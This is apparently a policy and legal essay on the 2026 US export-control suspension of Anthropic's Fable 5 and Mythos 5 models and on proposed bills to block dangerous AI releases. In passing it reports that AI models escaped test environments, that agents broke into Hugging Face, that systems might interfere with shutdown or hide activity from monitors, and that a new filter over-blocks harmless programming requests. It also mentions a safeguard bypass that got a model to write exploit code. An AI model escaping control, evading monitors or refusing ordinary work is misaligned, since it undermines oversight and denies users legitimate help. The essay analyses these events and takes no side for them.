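On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real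 time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Reuters obtained the letter three days later. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reported that Lutnick had written that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release.

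The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, after training a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick announced that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

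### How using a chatbot became an export

Export law has long applied inside the United States. If a company in Ohio shows controlled technical data to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is why a rule about foreigners could cover Anthropic's foreign staff in California.

Commerce may also tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence, in what officials call an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes such letters as fairly routine for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, where they name specific customers and often come before a public rule. No earlier letter had covered all foreigners worldwide.

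The law firm Mayer Brown set out the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. Either applies only if the export rules cover the model and using it counts as an export.

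Neither point was settled. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. A Biden administration rule had controlled model weights, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce it. Anthropic also wasn't sending its weights to customers, who typed questions and received answers from its servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce officials had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the department's website when Lutnick wrote his letter.

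Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give Commerce power over remote access, and takes the bill as a sign that the department lacks that power now. This is weaker evidence than the department's own opinions, since legislators sometimes propose a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims. The firm does think that, given what the models could reportedly do, the public record gave some basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but not for restricting every foreigner regardless of country or purpose.

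### Could a judge have stopped it?

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), but Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on court review. A challenger also loses much of the benefit of *Loper Bright*, because the Supreme Court based that ruling on the APA.

A challenger can still make a narrower claim, that the agency acted wholly outside its authority. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer argued this after Commerce put it on an export blacklist over forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed to consider the claim but found it unlikely to succeed, because a challenger has to show an extreme error, not just a mistaken reading of the law. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long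 throw in American football that rarely works. Commerce reversed its own published view on remote access, which would help a challenger, but perhaps not enough to win.

Constitutional claims are still open. A company could argue that the directive was a prior restraint without any *Freedman* safeguards, because it had no deadline, the government did not have to go to court, and the statute barred the ordinary form of review. The company would first have to persuade the judge that supplying a model's answers is speech. Philip Karn was in much the same position in his encryption case.

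Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5, and it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the export statute and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion filed on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The government could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide, much as Bernstein's encryption case ended.

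### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but that day it launched the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that officials had requested the limited launch and argued that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Sam Altman called it "bad news" on social media.

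The government issued no directive this time. Quartz (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre evaluated the model while OpenAI's engineers answered questions in Washington. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called "the green light" for a broad launch.

OpenAI's wait is a clear case of de facto licensing. No document required the company to wait, and it could in theory have refused, but two weeks earlier Commerce had shown what it could do to a competitor's model.

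The Supreme Court has ruled on this kind of informal pressure. In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission that wrote to book distributors listing titles it found objectionable. The commission could not ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it recommended prosecutions, and police officers visited afterwards to ask how they had responded. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Court held that this was a system of prior restraint, despite the state's claim that it was only giving advice. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the justices agreed unanimously that an official may not threaten private companies in order to suppress speech she dislikes.

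Those cases help an AI company less than they seem to, because officials may still ask and persuade, and a judge would need evidence that a request carried a threat. OpenAI has publicly described cooperating with officials, and the company itself wanted a gradual launch so it could test its safeguards. A customer would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court turned away people whose posts social media companies had removed after talking to the government, because they could not show that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were responsible for the removals.

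### The framework that stayed private

By mid-July the government's role had grown. Two people told CNBC that officials now chose which companies got early access to new frontier models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also reports a White House official's denial that the administration gives approvals. The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's announcement about Fable 5, or with Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which refers to "the US government's approval" of Mythos access.

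Officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August and briefed companies three days later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report that relays Axios. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the big developers still had not seen the details on the morning of the briefing. A White House official said that a document could be unclassified and still not public. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare.

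Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them. *Certified Safe*, which favours licensing, also recommends that officials keep some tests secret. But there is no need to keep secret how long a review lasts, who decides, or how a company can object. A start-up that did not attend the August briefing can ask officials whether its model is covered, but it cannot work that out in advance.

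The next public step went in the opposite direction. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promised four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

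- internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, and stop them hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent directors who receive the reports.

The accord creates no legal duty and no permit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also names no government auditor or common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But the accord left the June order, the unpublished framework and the export powers in place.

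In early October, Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 4 November its vice-chair, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, promised that it would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI companies within a week or two. Otherwise, he warned, "535 legislators" might write something that "could kill the industry" (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). By then, AI companies had been under the system for almost five months, and the government had not yet compiled its rules.

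### Was the danger real?

Few people disputed that the underlying model's abilities were dangerous. Anthropic itself said Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. It also conceded that someone would probably find a general way around Fable's safeguards eventually.

The other was the specific bypass that prompted the directive, and the public evidence for that is poor. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried produced the same attack code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own small models. Kimi is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable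 5 for these tasks.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government has published nothing that would let anyone check it. The company reports that Commerce's testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts did not support its stated reason for treating Fable 5 as an emergency.

A defender of the directive could say that Lutnick had to decide quickly. Someone had told him that the public could get past the safeguards on the most dangerous hacking model yet built, and a short suspension while engineers checked would be a reasonable response. This argument supports a suspension of a few days better than one of eighteen. A way past the safeguards that gives an attacker nothing new would not meet Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. The concern about GPT-5.6 was more general. OpenAI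 said the model found flaws in Chromium and Firefox but did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the tested conditions.

Later events supported the general fear but not the remedy of restricting public release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had escaped from test environments, where release controls have no effect. Helen Toner's point about risks inside the company also applies to the June directive.

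### Did officials behave like censors?

The theory behind the prior-restraint objection predicts that officials with open-ended power to refuse permission will refuse too readily, delay decisions, and favour their friends. The summer of 2026 is a small sample, but it fits the theory's predictions about procedure fairly well.

| Measure | Public standard | Fixed time limit | Route to a court |
|---|---|---|---|
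| Directive to Anthropic | None | None | Constitutional claims, or a claim of extreme error |
| Request to OpenAI | None | None | Only with proof of coercion |
| August framework | Unpublished | Up to 30 days before partners get the model; none after | The order creates no right to sue |
| Joint Commitment | General promises | Not applicable, since officials approve nothing | None |

The delays were shorter than one would expect from the theory. The Anthropic controls lasted 18 days and OpenAI waited 12 days, much less than the 50 to 57 days that the Supreme Court rejected in *Teitel*. But nothing obliged officials to finish in 18 days. They were dealing with two of the country's most prominent companies while customers and reporters watched, and a smaller developer might have waited much longer.

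Favouritism is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February and March, Trump and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the official record behind those actions "slim". Three months later, the administration restricted Anthropic's models and gave little explanation.

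Officials also held back OpenAI's model, which counts against revenge as the whole explanation. They were gentler with OpenAI, making a request instead of issuing an order, but OpenAI had shown them the model before launch and nobody had yet reported a bypass. But Anthropic had also let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release, so its cooperation did not protect it. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the quarrel affected the decision. In *Lakewood*, the justices objected to unguided permits because they let an official punish a critic without anyone being able to tell.

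The James Madison Institute predicted that officials would use such a power to extract concessions. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help the testers, advance copies of its reports on threats, and a significant amount of computing power for research. Anthropic described these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of joint work. They all concern security, not what the models say about politics. But Anthropic had just lost its best product and was in a poor position to refuse. Its tone also changed between 12 June, when it wrote that the government's action was not transparent, fair or grounded in technical facts, and 30 June, when it wrote of "a constructive resolution".

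The agency that does the testing, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has since become less independent. Two former officials said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the administration had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people quoted in the article hope that closeness to the President will bring it money and influence. But it also brings the people who test a model closer to those who might want to punish its maker.

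### What the delay cost

No one has published an estimate of how much users lost. Anthropic spoke of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but those people could still use its older models and its competitors' products, so they lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the best alternative. That loss was probably small for most users over 19 days, but it was larger for firms such as Legion that had built a product on the model.

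The harm to computer security is more awkward for the government, because the directive hurt the defenders that the June order was meant to help. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws lost access to it for two weeks. So did Anthropic's foreign employees, who presumably included some of the people working on its safeguards.

Some of the harm continued after the order ended. Anthropic admits that its new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. It had strong reason to accept this, because officials would notice a successful bypass but not a programmer whose question went unanswered. FDA reviewers face the same imbalance between visible and unnoticed mistakes.

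### No licence, or a better one?

Critics drew opposite conclusions from the same events. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that official influence over early access could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Cato later described the system as disguised licensing, which implies that the government should give up the power.

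The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also calls it licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, it grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy. It argues that officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while the President's family had money in a competitor. Nobody has shown that either happened, but no published rule would prevent it. The think tank wants Congress to replace the current power with one that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote of Congress to reverse the decision.

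On the night Washington restricted its models, Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That position is somewhat surprising from the company with the most to complain about, but critics who think licensing protects incumbents have reason to discount it.

The episode is good evidence against letting officials restrict releases without a written law. It is weaker evidence against a licensing statute, because one with public criteria, a deadline and review by a judge was never tried. In the Fable case, such a statute would have required officials to state what the bypass let people do, and Anthropic could have shown a court that Haiku 4.5 let them do it too. The statute would not have fixed the weakness of the tests, or stopped a frightened official from refusing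 first and gathering evidence later.

The events also weaken the case for having no licensing law. The United States had none in June 2026, and developers still needed permission. Just Security expects Commerce to go on sending private, one-off directives unless the government considers broader safety rules. Anyone who wants AI companies to be free to release models without asking would therefore need Congress to narrow the export statute, and would have to persuade it that no model will ever justify using that statute. Supporters of licensing would also have to address the export powers, because if a licensing law left them unchanged, a developer could satisfy every published test and still receive another directive.

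## Can a power to block dangerous models meet the objections?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline under rules that nobody outside the government could read. Over the following months, members of Congress and Anthropic tried to write public rules. Most of their proposals would let a developer release a model without asking permission but give the government a legal way to stop it.

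Two U.S. House bills date from 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a serious incident. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Lieu's argument that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

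Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a third bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine covered models before release for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

Two draft bills have no bill number. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar over a duty to design models to prevent catastrophes and a power to block unsafe releases. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, noted in September that the senators had published no text. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft under which a federal judge would decide whether to block a release. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would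 let Washington block?* relays the draft's terms from Politico.

In the table, the last three columns follow press accounts, which leave several points open.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | NSA, under Commerce rules | The government; details unsettled | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
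| Before or after release | Either; also training and internal use | After an incident | Before release, and again after substantial changes | Before release | Either |
| Standard of danger | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage | An incident such as 10 deaths, $100m in damage or loss of control | Serious cyber threats; help with certain weapons | Catastrophic risk; wording unsettled | Imminent threat of over 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1bn in damage |
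| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None | 30 days, plus 30 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Who goes to court | The developer, after a final order | The developer | Not reported | The developer | The government |
| Who carries the burden | The Secretary in the agency hearing; the developer in court | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported | Presumably the government, which asks for the order |
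| If officials do nothing | The model stays available | The model stays available, but silence on an appeal means refusal | The developer may release after the deadline | Release presumably goes ahead | The model stays available |
| Open weights | Covers publication; can't recall copies | Aimed at hosted services | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Freedman* safeguards | Time limit; the others in part | Court review, but no time limit | A long time limit | Court review, at the developer's expense | Court review and probably the burden |

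### Which of them is a permit?

Only the American AI Security Act comes close to a licence. A developer could not release a covered model during the NSA's review, and would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so an official who did nothing could delay a model for up to sixty days but not indefinitely. Congress chose much the same arrangement for new drugs in 1938. Each substantial modification would require another review, so the delays could add up to several months a year.

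Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, a release is lawful until an official orders otherwise. Anthropic's draft gives officials even less power, because Commerce could only ask a judge for the order. Under all three proposals, customers can use a model if Commerce fails to act or can't decide whether to block it.

The FRONTIER Act does contain a true licence, but it applies to auditors. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an "independent verification organization". The auditor would need a licence from Commerce, which would require proof of independence from the AI industry. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both, though nobody has reliable figures for that calculation. It would have to refer any imminent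 catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice, a technology trade group, objecting that the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further than a licence. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a protective agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm says the criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Of the 2026 bills, this one comes closest to the moratorium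 that Mark and Scher consider hardest to defend on free-speech grounds.

### How long could an official act alone?

If a court treats a model as speech, the natural test is whether the law has the *Freedman* safeguards: a short, fixed time limit, prompt review by a court, and the burden of proof on the government. The FRONTIER Act meets the time limit requirement better than the court review requirement.

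The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. He would first have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would expire after 45 days at most. A developer that wanted a hearing would have ten days to apply, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the application. The order would lapse a week after the decision, so it could end by day 37 if the developer applied on the first day. To keep the model offline longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and he could renew it indefinitely if he made new findings each time.

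No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, with one exception for constitutional claims. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a judge might never examine it. The 45 days are not much shorter than the delay that the Supreme Court rejected in *Teitel*. The constitutional exception covers only claims that the section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. A developer that accepted the law but thought one particular order violated its freedom of speech might not qualify, although courts usually require very clear wording before they let a statute bar a constitutional claim.

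If the FRONTIER Act had been in force in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to describe the dangerous conduct to Anthropic, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. At a hearing, Anthropic could have seen all the information he relied on, presumably including the Amazon researchers' report. This would have been a big improvement on a letter with no details. But the controls lasted only 18 days, so they would have ended before the company could ask a judge to review the evidence. The public might not have seen the order, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

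The AI Kill Switch Act has the opposite fault. A company could appeal an order directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the order would have no expiry date. The company could also ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours. The system would stay off in the meantime, and if he didn't reply within five days, the request would count as refused. *Freedman* was meant to prevent officials from keeping expression off the market by doing nothing, as the Secretary could here.

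The American AI Security Act sets a fixed limit of sixty days, but that is longer than the delay in *Teitel*, and MeriTalk describes no duty on the government to go to court. The NSA also has interests of its own. In the 1990s it supported limits on encryption because encryption made its eavesdropping harder, and since it breaks into foreign computers, it would have reasons to want a new hacking model to itself for a while. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. He may well be right, but the NSA could do the tests and another part of government could make the final decision.

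### What would the government have to prove?

In the agency hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would also decide whether the evidence met that standard. Once the case reached court, the burden would largely shift to the developer, who would have to persuade the judge that the final order was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. *Freedman*, by contrast, required the censor to prove its case to a judge.

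The bill's standard of danger is also looser than its name suggests, and much easier to meet than Justice Stewart's test in the Pentagon Papers case. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the listed harms in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. An "imminent" one is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster isn't near. A Secretary could stop a model because it could help with a biological weapon, even if nobody was known to be planning an attack.

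Two exclusions narrow the standard. The Secretary could not rely on information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. So Anthropic could not have used this exclusion by arguing that older models found the same flaws as Fable 5. It would have had to argue that those models made the help "publicly available", a phrase from another part of the definition. The bill also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't contribute materially.

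The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the opposite complaint, that the government would learn of many incidents but could act only on large ones. The bill makes developers report four kinds of safety incident, three of which, including the theft of a model's weights, must be reported even if they cause no harm. But an emergency order would require a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

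The AI Kill Switch Act avoids prediction by requiring an incident first. Qualifying incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people, but also some that hurt nobody, such as a system interfering with a shutdown instruction or hiding its activity from its monitors. The incident must occur outside structured testing, which could exclude the case that made the bill topical. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test, using a model the company had not released.

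Acting after an incident doesn't automatically avoid the rule against prior restraint. In *Near*, Minnesota stopped a newspaper's future issues because of its past ones, and the Supreme Court called that censorship. The government's better precedent is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Court allowed New York to close an adult bookshop because people used it for prostitution, which had nothing to do with the books. An order to stop an AI agent from breaking into computers resembles the bookshop case, but an order to withdraw a chatbot because of its answers resembles *Near*.

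### A draft from a company it would regulate

Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best of the five. Officials could not act against a model until they had persuaded a judge on the federal trial court in Washington, and the party seeking a court order normally has to prove its case. The order would still be a prior restraint if the model were speech, so the judge would need a very good reason to grant it. Courts might accept a reason like an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape.

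The company would also gain from these terms. Its draft would bar every other federal department and officer from suspending a model and override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would let AI companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors suggests that paying evaluators from a central fund and assigning them at random would be a stronger precaution.

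According to The News International, reporters noted that the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are high. They are, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, so they don't show that Anthropic wrote itself an easy standard. The more important difference is that Anthropic's proposal puts a judge in place of the Commerce Secretary, who had shut off the company's best product in June.

Anthropic used looser wording in a letter of 15 October to Governor Newsom, who had asked a panel of experts for proposals on AI safety. The company wrote that if a review found that a model posed "a serious risk", the government should be able to ask a court to block it. CNA reports that Anthropic also opposed compulsory kill switches for whole models and preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one agent or cutting off one customer. Lieu's bill already allows for those steps, since it requires companies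 to be able to suspend a single account and any order to be proportionate to the incident. But it also requires companies to be able to shut the whole system down, in case the narrower steps fail.

Some critics distrust Anthropic's motives more generally. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and notes that it has never released one. Rules that make it harder to publish weights would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic. That is a reason to examine what Anthropic's draft would do to open-weight developers, but it doesn't weaken the argument for requiring a judge, which civil-liberties lawyers made about film boards sixty years earlier.

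### Safeguards whether or not weights are speech

Congress could try to write a law that works whether or not the courts classify model weights as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, although it is unclear whether weights are speech.

This would be sensible insurance, because if Congress assumed that weights were machinery and the Supreme Court disagreed five years later, the country could lose its safety law after coming to depend on it. The safeguards would also be useful if the Court agreed with Congress. Deadlines, published reasons and review by a judge make it harder for an official to use a vague permit to punish a company he dislikes, whether it makes newspapers or turbines.

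The biggest risk lies in making the government prove that a model is dangerous. Testers may miss a danger, so most doubtful models would be released under this rule. The same rule does less harm in film censorship, where a board's failure to prove obscenity means that the public sees a film that may be in poor taste. Drug law instead makes the manufacturer prove that a drug is safe, and a supporter of licensing might reasonably prefer that approach for models that could help start an epidemic.

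A law could adopt some of the safeguards without the full burden. For tests of a model's actions, such as breaking into a network, Congress could follow Justice O'Connor's opinion in the Dallas case and require only a deadline and prompt access to a court. Congress could put the whole burden on the government when an official objects to what a model explains. It could also let a judge halt a release for two weeks on limited evidence and require much stronger evidence for a longer halt.

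### Will the power grow, or come too late?

Critics of licensing expect any standing power to grow, however carefully Congress words it. They can cite Commerce's private letters, which once covered only particular customers, and the tariffs that President Trump based on a 1977 emergency law. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) criticizes a similar drift in the debate over Chinese AI. The government itself identified the misconduct as fraudulent access to American models and chip smuggling, but the policy debate moved on to open-weight models.

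The AI Kill Switch Act is more open to the objections than the other July bill. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule each year. At first it would apply to operators that earned at least $500 million from a system in the previous year, but the Secretary could change that figure. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce raise its thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. But more developers will pass 10^26 operations as training gets cheaper.

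The FRONTIER Act also tries to stop officials from using older powers instead. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken on that ground. This clause is the strongest answer to the critics in any of the bills, but an official who claimed a smaller or different danger could argue that it didn't apply. Lutnick's June letter was about foreign military intelligence services exploiting the models, and a future Secretary could write the same letter without mentioning catastrophe. To prevent that, Congress would have to amend the export statute as well.

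Supporters of stronger controls worry more about speed. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with it, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the model. The AI Kill Switch Act mainly covers companies that offer a system through an interface or a hosted service, so a company that only published weights would probably fall outside it.

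Courts can act quickly if the government knows what to ask for. In June 1971 a judge temporarily stopped the *New York Times* from publishing more about the Pentagon Papers, two days after its first article on them. But the newspaper was publishing in instalments, while a developer can publish all of a model's weights in an afternoon. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report on a new model's abilities and risks "before or when" it releases the model, so officials might first read the report while people were already downloading the weights. An auditor could warn officials earlier, but only the very largest companies would need one, so a smaller company could publish a dangerous model that no official or licensed auditor had looked at.

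Requiring developers to give the government two weeks' notice before publishing weights above the threshold would deal with much of this. The government could use that time to test the model and go to court, and if it did neither, the developer could publish. This is close to what the Supreme Court required of Maryland in *Freedman*, but neither July bill includes such a rule, and the press accounts of the other three proposals don't mention one. Two weeks might be too short for good tests, and the rule would do nothing about weights published abroad.

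### After the November election

As of 1 December 2026, no proposal to block dangerous models had become law. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both houses of that Congress in the elections of 3 November.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The summary by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), explains that the July version was meant to displace state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audits of AI systems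 that help to build their successors. Obernolte, her co-author on the bill, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends, but on 26 November Broadband Breakfast still listed it in the Homeland Security Committee. The American AI Security Act was before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and the Senate negotiators had not moved their draft forward by late October. House Democrats elected Lieu caucus chair on 18 November, which will help him set the agenda in January. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will be one of the new House members. He is calling for independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them.

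Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Trump will still be President. With at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.
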